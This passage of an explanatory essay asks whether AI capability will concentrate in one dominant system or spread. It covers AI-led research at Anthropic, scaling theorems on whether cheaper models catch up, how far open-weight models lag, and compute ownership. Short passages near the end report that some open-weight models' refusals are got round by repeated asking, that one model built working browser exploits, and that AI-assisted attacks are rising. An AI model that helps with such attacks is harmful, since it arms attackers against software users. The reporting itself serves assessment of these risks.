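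The close race among the leading companies does not refute the case for one dominant system. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected a lead to become decisive once AI did much of the research, and AI did very little of it for most of the years since 2008.

### AI that does AI research

This has begun to change, and the most detailed figures come from Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "leading" work is less clearly defined than doing it. The exact number therefore deserves less weight than the change over six months.

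Other evidence from the company supports this. Anthropic tested Claude on difficult moments in real research sessions, when it was unclear what to try next. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing the next step is a large part of research. Choosing what to aim for is another, and Anthropic's report described a substantial gap there between Claude and people, according to the news site The State of AI.

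The effect on speed is less clear. In a poll of 130 research staff, also described by The State of AI, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 said that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

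These statements can both be true, because producing more is not the same as making progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* (2026) reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at the company. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the problem. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest as slow as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

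1 / (1 − *p*)

Speeding up a quarter of the work in this way makes the whole about 1.33 times as fast. Half the work gives a factor of 2, and 90% gives 10. Anthropic's 26% cannot be used directly in the formula because it measures who led the work, not how long it would have taken. Still, the formula explains how AI could take over a large part of a laboratory's work before research became much faster, and why the last few tasks to be automated would matter most. Intel's engineers in Yudkowsky's example had the same problem, because their excellent computers did little to relieve the real constraint.

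Anthropic described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress might stall, which the company thinks is unlikely. AI might continue to multiply what people can do while people choose the direction, so that a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might take over its own development completely. Anthropic places itself on the second path. Several companies could keep pace with one another on that path if they had comparable tools.

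The feedback loop at the centre of Yudkowsky's argument therefore exists, at least in a weak form. But his argument also requires one project to run the loop much faster than everyone else. Anthropic's figures cannot show that, because its competitors are using AI in their research too.

A broader trend has the same limitation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length used to double every seven months. By the spring of 2026 it was doubling about every four months, and in November METR estimated 3.6. A runaway lead requires doubling times that shorten, but these have shortened far more gradually than in the example where each was half the last. The trend also tracks the best models regardless of who makes them, so it would look the same if the leading companies were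 all accelerating together.

### Observations that would separate the two views

The most useful measurement would be the gap in months between the leading developer and the next as AI takes over more of the research. If the gap grows as the leader's AI does more of the work, and rivals do not close it by hiring and copying, the case for one dominant system becomes much stronger. If AI leads most of the research at several companies and they remain a few months apart, the prediction that a lead compounds will have failed a fair test. Because a company can keep its best model to itself, outsiders would need to compare internal models as well as public releases, and the speed of research at each company.

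A steady time gap between the leader and its rival would be less reassuring if progress became very fast. A six-month lead means little when capability takes a year to double, but if capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader 64 times as capable as its rival. Whether that would be a decisive advantage depends on what the leader could do with the extra capability.

Companies that develop leading models now sell access to them, so customers and even competitors benefit from their progress. If a developer instead withheld its strongest model for a year, used it for research and was then far ahead of its competitors, that would be good evidence that gains can stay inside one project. If competitors had caught up by then, Hanson's view would look more plausible.

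Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, proposed a test based on world output. He predicted that it would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which nobody could overlook, and it would give many firms and governments time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect that a superintelligent system could appear before any such growth. If they are right, the test's result may come too late to be useful.

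Byrnes's own version would gain support if a small group matched the leading models with a tiny fraction of their computing power, using a method based little on LLMs. In 2025 he guessed that the new method would probably arrive within 5 to 25 years, so its absence would be little evidence against his view in 2030 but would count against it in 2050.

The patchwork hypothesis is easier to test, and researchers could start now. They could give the same budget and the same varied set of hard tasks to two teams, one of specialised agents from different developers and the other of copies of the best general model. If the mixed team does better across many fields, Tomašev and colleagues are probably right about where general ability will come from. If the copies do better, there could still be millions of agents, but they would be built on very few designs.

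## Arguments about whether AI capability concentrates or spreads

When one company trains a model that can do something new, others want to do it too. Whether they can afford to, and how soon, helps determine whether there will be one dominant system or many. A popular argument is that AI, which now runs in huge data centres, may move onto people's desks, as computing did after the 1960s.

### The mainframe analogy

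Ahn's Brookings Institution commentary *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* (2026) makes a qualified version of this argument. Phones and laptops increasingly contain chips designed for AI, small models are improving, and AI on a device can use the owner's files without sending them anywhere. Ahn expects a few organizations to go on training the core models centrally, and personal devices to run those models and adapt them to their owners. In Barnett's terms, development would stay concentrated, while service provision and some of the control would spread.

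The personal computer also depended on distant suppliers, since hardly anyone could make a microprocessor. But Intel made money by selling chips, whereas an AI developer may earn more by keeping a model's weights and charging for each use. Personal AI therefore requires both cheap hardware and a developer willing to distribute the weights of a very expensive model.

Ahn hopes that personal AI will make society more resilient. If every investment firm relied on the same model, one flaw in it could affect the whole market, while firms with their own models would make different mistakes. This benefit is doubtful if all the firms build their models from the same two or three core models, which may pass on the shared flaws that worried Hubinger.

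Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, point out that PCs took over when they became good enough for what people needed, though they never outperformed mainframes. To see how much AI work personal machines could do, they tested over 20 small models on about a million single questions, including real requests to ChatGPT. The best small model of 2023 handled 23.2% of them, and the best of 2025 handled 71.3%. Using whichever small model did best on each question raised the share to 88.7%, though in practice nobody knows in advance which model to use. Results also varied by type of question. In architecture and engineering, at least one small model could handle about 99% of the chat requests but only about 41% of the reasoning problems.

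*Thin Is In*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues the opposite. A chatbot needs only a text box and a connection, so it works as well on the cheapest phone as on a powerful PC. Agents need even less from the user's machine, because everything between the request and the result can happen elsewhere. OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, sits on the user's computer but normally relies on models in the cloud. Data centres' demand for memory has also caused a shortage that is making laptops and phones more expensive. The shortage may pass, but according to the essay, people may have built their working habits around remote AI by then.

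Sharing a machine saves energy too. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip got at least 1.4 times as many correct answers per watt as a high-end Apple computer running the same model. Handling 64 requests at once, instead of one at a time, raised the data-centre chip's output per unit of energy by a further factor of 11 to 20. One person's computer usually has only one request to work on. This energy saving updates Carr's argument about idle servers and gives central suppliers a cost advantage that does not depend on Grosch's law.

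The same study simulated a system that sent easy questions to small local models and hard ones to a large remote model. This system used roughly 60% to 80% less energy than sending everything to the large model. But most of the saving came from using smaller models, which a data centre can also run, so the result is better evidence for small models than for personal machines. People may still prefer their own machine for privacy, or because nobody can cut off their access.

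So the analogy fits everyday questions fairly well but not the hardest work. It also barely covers a developer with a modest budget who wants to train a model instead of downloading one.

### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the consequences of such a fall into two. The *access effect* is that more people can afford any given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

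One thought experiment has a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As training becomes more efficient, the large company is the first to reach some new ability, called Capability X. The smaller firm reaches it later, and the individual later still. By then the company's models are much better, because the improvement that helped the individual also helped the company. People who argue about whether AI is concentrating or spreading may be looking at different parts of this process, since Capability X spreads to everyone while the company stays ahead.

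A leader can lose its advantage if performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times the compute has almost no room to improve. A leader may still keep its customers for other reasons, such as the trouble of switching. In a direct contest, however, a tiny lead can matter a lot. For example, a trading program slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit.

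### A gap that grows and then closes

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) calculates how large the leader's advantage would be over time by comparing a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go 2.8 times as far. *Effective compute*, which accounts for both improvements, therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the fixed budget and 14-fold at the frontier.

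They measured performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. With effective compute *C*, the loss is

*L* = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, and halving the rest takes about 90 times as much compute.

As an example with rounder numbers, suppose error is *C*^−0.154, where *C* is effective compute, and *C* grows 4-fold a year for the developer with a fixed budget and 16-fold a year for the one at the frontier. Both start with *C* = 1 and therefore an error of 1.

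| Years | Error, fixed budget | Error, frontier | Gap in error | Gap in log(1/error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 4.3 |

The frontier developer halves its error every 1.6 years and the fixed-budget developer every 3.2 years. The gap between their errors widens at first, peaks at 0.25 after 3.2 years, and then shrinks, because the frontier developer has little error left to remove while the other is still removing a lot.

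The last column compares the same two developers by ratio. The fixed-budget developer makes 1.24 times as many errors after one year, about 8 times as many after ten and about 70 times as many after twenty. The natural logarithm of that ratio rises by 0.154 × log(16/4), or about 0.21, every year indefinitely. The two columns are consistent, because a difference can shrink towards zero while the ratio grows. If one factory makes 10 faulty parts in a million and another makes 1, the difference is negligible to most customers, but the first factory still makes ten times as many faulty parts.

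### Bounded and unbounded measures

A year later the same three researchers and two colleagues asked when the gap closes in general. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider any measure of performance *P*(*C*) that changes smoothly and never falls as compute grows. They call it *meek* if, for every starting point *C*₀ and every pair of growth factors *b* > *a* > 1,

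*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

A measure is *mighty* if someone whose compute grows more slowly does not eventually do about as well on it as someone whose compute grows faster. The gap between them may grow forever or settle at a constant size.

The first theorem is that every bounded measure is meek. If a score has an upper limit, both developers approach the same highest value as their compute grows without end, so the difference between their scores shrinks to zero. This covers any test scored from 0% to 100%.

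An unbounded measure can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. The boundary is log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. For an unbounded measure that grows in a reasonably regular way, the gap closes if and only if

*P*(*C*) / log log *C* → 0 as *C* → ∞

The boundary lies there because taking the logarithm of compute twice leaves a gap between the two developers that neither closes nor grows without limit. The first logarithm is *t* log *b* + log *C*₀ for one developer and *t* log *a* + log *C*₀ for the other, and over time the ratio between these approaches log *b* / log *a*. The second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference. With growth factors of 16 and 4, the difference approaches log 2, or about 0.69.

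Hardly anything people measure grows as slowly as log log *C*, which rises by only 0.69 when *C* goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations. In practice, a measure with no upper limit is therefore almost always mighty.

But the same ability can often be measured on either a bounded or an unbounded scale. Accuracy is bounded, while the number of nines in it (99% has two and 99.9% has three) is not. In the example above, the frontier's lead over the fixed-budget developer grows by one nine about every eleven years. A claim that the gap in some ability is closing may therefore reflect the choice of scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap commercial models had been catching up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The test has a top score, so the gap would have to close eventually even if the best models kept improving in ways the test could not measure.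 The share of today's questions that a laptop can handle is bounded too, and people with better AI will probably ask harder questions.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to build a scale without this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, using the overlaps between tests to place easy and hard ones on a single scale. Capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year.

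By those figures, a developer who never used more compute would fall behind by one such step about every two years. But the estimate of 0.3 is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, and at the top of that range the gap would barely grow. The units also have no fixed value to a user, so a steadily growing gap on this scale could matter more or less over time.

### Danger thresholds, contests and long tasks

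The right measure depends on the question. Some dangers appear once a model is good enough, for example, to guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a weapon. A frontier developer's lead beyond that level doesn't protect against these dangers, so the relevant measure is when the trailing developer reaches it.

Suppose the danger begins when error falls to 10%. In the example, the frontier reaches that level after 5.4 years and the fixed-budget developer after 10.8. If the danger begins at 1%, they reach it after 10.8 and 21.6 years. The fixed-budget developer always takes twice as long, so the delay between them grows from 5.4 years to 10.8, even though the gap in error is shrinking by then. A smaller gap in performance therefore doesn't imply a shorter delay. Governments would have longer to prepare for dangers that require lower error, but less careful developers would eventually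 reach all of them.

Real delays are much shorter. Fogelson and colleagues report that cheaper open-weight models often match expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. Open-weight developers do not keep to a fixed budget, and they can learn from what the leaders have done.

A contest between rivals needs a different calculation. Researchers often give each player in a game a strength, so that a player with strength *s* beats one with strength *r* a fraction *s* / (*s* + *r*) of the time. In several board games, strength has grown as a power of training compute. If strength in the example were 1/error, the frontier system would beat the fixed-budget one 55% of the time after one year, 65% after three and 89% after ten.

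Two AI systems that keep improving would both approach a 100% win rate against an opponent who never improves, and the difference between their win rates would disappear. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a better program's extra strength hardly matters against humans, though it matters a great deal against other programs.

A cyberattacker needs enough skill to exploit a weakness, but a defender with a better model may already have found and repaired it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could protect others in this way. They doubt that it would work as well in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. So the lead of frontier models offers some protection, but mainly where defenders can act first.

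The length of task that a model can complete is another unbounded measure. Suppose a job consists of *n* steps and the model fails at each one with probability *e*. It finishes the whole job half the time when

*n* = log(0.5) / log(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.69 / *e*

A small difference in reliability can make a large difference in how long a model can work unsupervised. If we treat the errors in the table as chances of failing at a step, the fixed-budget model can manage jobs of about 5 steps after ten years, and the frontier model about 49. After twenty years, the figures are 49 and about 3,500.

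Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so cheaper models eventually serve her almost as well as the best ones. The other wants to give the AI the longest job possible, so he will always gain from a better model.

Their own projection starts with GPT-4 in 2023 and assumes that the length of task a frontier model can complete doubles every seven months. By 2040, a fixed-budget model would complete four-hour tasks almost as reliably as a frontier model. But the longest task it could complete half the time would take people about 5,700 hours, compared with 46 million hours for the frontier model. They describe this as a stylized estimate, not a forecast. Nobody has a test for a task that long, which is more than 20,000 working years, but governments and large companies do carry out projects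 of that size. If AI could do them, the difference in task length would matter even if both models did ordinary office work equally well.

### Budgets, secrets and copied models

The theorems describe what happens eventually and give no dates. In the example, the gap between two developers who started level would widen for three years, even on a bounded measure. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, it would widen for about ten. Gundlach and colleagues put the peak of the gap in the early to middle 2020s for someone with GPT-2's training budget, which they take to be $25,000 to $50,000. They expected the peak around 2027 for models with seven billion weights, which by their account were the state of the art in about 2023. For a law in force from 2027 to 2030, the period when the gap is widening may matter more than where it ends up.

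The calculations also assume that frontier spending keeps growing. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop that could sustain this growth, in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and their payments buy more compute. The loop depends on customers being willing to pay for better models. If most of them only want a bounded job done well, such as transcribing meetings, they will eventually switch to something cheaper and the leader will have less to spend. Customers with contests to win or very long tasks to finish would keep paying. The choice between bounded and unbounded measures therefore affects how fast the leader's budget grows as well as the value of what it buys.

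Secrecy could slow the followers down. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Fogelson and colleagues reply that followers still catch up on bounded measures as long as some progress is shared, however slow that progress is. This is true, but catching up can take a very long time. If the fixed-budget developer benefited only from hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, it would halve its error every 13 years instead of every 3.2.

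Developers differ considerably in their methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability, which is about three years of progress if compute grows 4-fold a year. Even so, the study attributes most of the advance at the frontier to more compute. Better methods had their largest effect on weaker models, reducing the compute needed for a modest level of capability by a factor of up to 8,000. This supports the access effect and suggests that secret methods alone would not keep a company at the frontier for long.

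*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, helps followers. The examples so far assume that each developer trains alone and shares only general progress with the others. A follower that distils also gets some of the benefit of the leader's spending, so its progress depends partly on how fast the leader moves and how freely the leader sells access. If the leader publishes its weights, or somebody steals them, the follower does not need to train a model at all.

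The argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Returns diminish because there is only so much to learn about predicting that text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, or for training on data that models have generated themselves. Either method can teach skills that the text does not contain, and the formula for loss would then no longer describe how much a model gains from extra compute.

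Running a model is a separate expense, and here the gap closes faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that the price of running a model of given quality falls 9-fold a year. A user with a fixed budget for each answer can then run larger and larger models, and eventually the best one there is. This assumes that the owner lets others run it, or sells access at close to cost.

Even if two companies had equally good models, one could run many more copies or let each copy work on a problem for much longer. A company with a million copies could search a million programs for security flaws while its rival with ten copies searched ten, and a score for the model alone would not capture this difference. Fogelson and colleagues extend their theorems to the time a model spends on a single task, but leave open what happens when a leader spends more on both training and running its models,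 or uses its budget to do many more tasks.

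## How concentrated AI is in 2026

Figures for how concentrated AI is in 2026 depend on whether they measure who makes the models, who runs them or who directs them. They also depend on the scale used, because a gap between developers can narrow on one scale while widening on another.

### How far open-weight models lag

The usual measure of concentration in AI development is the *lag*, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Epoch AI calculates the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of about three months, or 7 points, since the start of 2023. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since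 January.

The rise from three months to four is too small to count as a trend. The first estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch also calculated the two figures differently, averaging the first over levels of the index and the second over the days from 1 January to 28 May. The gap also varies a lot from case to case. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

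Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain converts it to time. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so an 8-point gap should equal a lag of nearly seven months. Epoch reports an average of four months because the scores are uncertain and it counts a near tie as catching up. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153, so strictly speaking K2.6 was five months behind. But if a two-point difference is noise, K2.6 had also caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag is counted from the next record, on 11 December, which makes it just over four months. If Epoch required a higher score instead of a near tie, its average would be six months.

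With a steady lag, open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones did a few months earlier, so they are neither catching up nor falling further behind in time. The gap in points still widens if the frontier speeds up. Before September 2024, the frontier gained 6 points a year, so a four-month lag equaled 2 points. The same lag now equals nearly 5. A government would get as much warning as before of what open-weight models will be able to do, but a company competing against them would have more than twice the lead in points.

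The lag also grows by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights, so measuring it on release day understates how far behind open-weight models are on average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release, and several earlier flagships were two to six months behind at theirs.

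Followers have kept up with far less computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scored 148, with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. We would expect this pattern if followers benefit from the leaders' discoveries.

The short lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their weights, and some have become more selective. Meta, whose Llama model had closed the gap in 2024, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only as a hosted service. Alibaba publishes many models but also limited Qwen3-Max to a hosted service. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek also withheld their weights, the lag could grow by months without any change in what Chinese developers can build.

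Closed development is concentrated too, but no single company is far ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported October scores of 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The three-point gap represents less than three months of progress.

### The lag in cyber capabilities

An average over many tests can hide a longer lag in a particular skill. In September 2026, for instance, open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*. The lag in computer security matters more, because defenders can use that time to prepare.

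The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own estimate in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The two ends of the range come from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second result less because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses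 track of a long plan.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at the upper end of AISI's range. By then Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on a security version of Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). The frontier had since reached 171.

So the lag in cyber capabilities may have shortened and then lengthened again. AISI's comparison ended with closed models from February, before GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made large jumps in April, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat those jumps as quickly. But AISI and Epoch used different tests, and Epoch based some of its scores on only a few tests. GLM-5.3's weights had also been public for over a month by mid-October, so its lag on release day was shorter. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*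 describes a US government series that is consistent with a roughly steady gap, with Chinese models improving at hacking since early 2025 but always staying behind American ones.

### What the lag leaves out

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

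If a laboratory uses a model for five months before releasing it, an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier is nine months behind the laboratory. Developers of open-weight models also keep some models to themselves before release. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised the weights for the end of the month. The true lag therefore depends on the difference between the two delays, neither of which is known for most models. If closed laboratories started to hold their best models back for longer, the published lag would shrink while the real one grew, because open-weight models would be catching up with a public frontier that had stopped advancing.

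Test scores may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, though none met Epoch's standards reliably. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The sample is small and comes from one organization, but the result suggests that a four-month lag on tests could be longer on real work.

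However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it tested, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

It is also hard to predict a model's effect on the world from its test scores. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits the fear that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would be a disaster. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 was that capable, although Epoch scores it five points below Mythos. In early October, he had argued that little had changed in the month after its release. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which people named "Black October". Lambert conceded that "fine" might not have been the right word for the situation, but still largely held that open models speed up existing trouble instead of creating a new kind.

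One of his examples was an Epoch experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attack could steal files from a visitor's computer, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, so Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step. But his early evidence was weak, because a month is not long for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice.

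### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Service provision is harder to measure, because no public data covers all the requests AI models answer or shows who hosts the models. The best substitute is the ownership of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter.

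A company that owns AI chips may not use them to run a chatbot. Meta and Google use many of theirs to choose advertisements and posts, and the cloud companies rent out many more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in its figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates the total compute that the leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

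| Developer | Best estimate, millions of H100s | 90% range | Where most of it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | Its own |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million, which would make the five developers' share 38%. If new chips take longer to install than Epoch assumes, the total could be as low as 12 million and the share about half. The rest probably includes smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

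OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the total, and their share is growing. In Epoch's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. They could not keep quadrupling their compute for long after that, because their growth would depend on how fast the world could make chips.

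Use is therefore concentrating in two companies that own very little of the equipment they use and rent the rest, often from competitors. Anthropic rents from Google, and has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre in Memphis and part of another. The large cloud companies also offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as open-weight ones. A business that switches from a closed model to an open-weight one may still be using Amazon's or Microsoft's machines. Publishing a model's weights allows thousands of firms to host it, but they may not buy the chips to do so.

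### Data centres and smaller machines

The leading models run in data centers that use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

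Even so, no single site holds most of the world's AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch's July list of more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, represented about 27% of the world total. Some of the rest may be in large sites that Epoch has not found. China had three of the top 60. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest data centres had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models even though their data centres are far smaller than the largest American ones.

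A training run can also use several sites at once. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing industry focus, citing Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the Columbus sites exceed a gigawatt, about half of it for AI. Developers seldom reveal which sites they used to train a model, so outsiders cannot be sure which model is the largest trained this way.

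Training across a company's own campuses is very different from training over the public internet on machines that belong to many people. A rule based on finding one enormous building could miss a run across Google's campuses. Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1 over the public internet in November 2024, but it scored 100 on Epoch's index, far below the best model's 137 at the time.

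Models that run on personal machines are about a year behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier of a year earlier or less. Google's Gemma 4 31B, published in April 2026, has 31 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each and so fit on a good gaming card. It scored 142, about the level of the frontier between December 2024 and March 2025, which is a lag of 12 to 15 months. This is only one model, though, and perhaps not the best of its size.

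The shorter lag of three or four months applies to much larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, so at one byte each it would need a terabyte of memory, or about thirty gaming cards. Anyone can download such a model, but running it well takes a server that few households own.

Other physical forms of AI are at earlier stages. Orbital data centres were experimental by November 2025, when the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100. Humanoid robots had reached small-scale production. The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 were shipped in 2025.

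### Users, providers and attackers

Control over which tasks AI does is spread very widely. OpenAI alone has about a billion users, and each decides what to ask. This is also true of agents that work for hours, since somebody still has to give them a goal.

According to AISI, the provider of a closed model can monitor use, ban customers, improve the safeguards when somebody finds a way round them, and withdraw the model. Changing or withdrawing a model also affects businesses that have done nothing wrong but have built products on it. With open weights, a business can keep using the same model for as long as it likes.

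A provider's power to withdraw a model matters less if customers have a good substitute. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government's order, the best open-weight model published that month was GLM-5.2. It scored 152 on Epoch's index, about nine months of progress behind Fable 5's 162. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost the same as Fable 5, so for most customers a rival closed provider was better protection than open weights. Open weights would matter more if a government gave all the closed providers the same order.

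Developers do not have complete control over their own models either. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, OpenAI shares the revenue but does not operate the machines. Epoch estimates that counting these machines would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute. In Barnett's example of rented servers, the customers decided what ran because the owner needed their money. OpenAI and Anthropic are now in the same position as those customers. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year, which gives SpaceX a strong reason to keep the machines Anthropic rents running.

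The safeguards that come with open-weight models are weak even before anyone removes them. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied after only a few more requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

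*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

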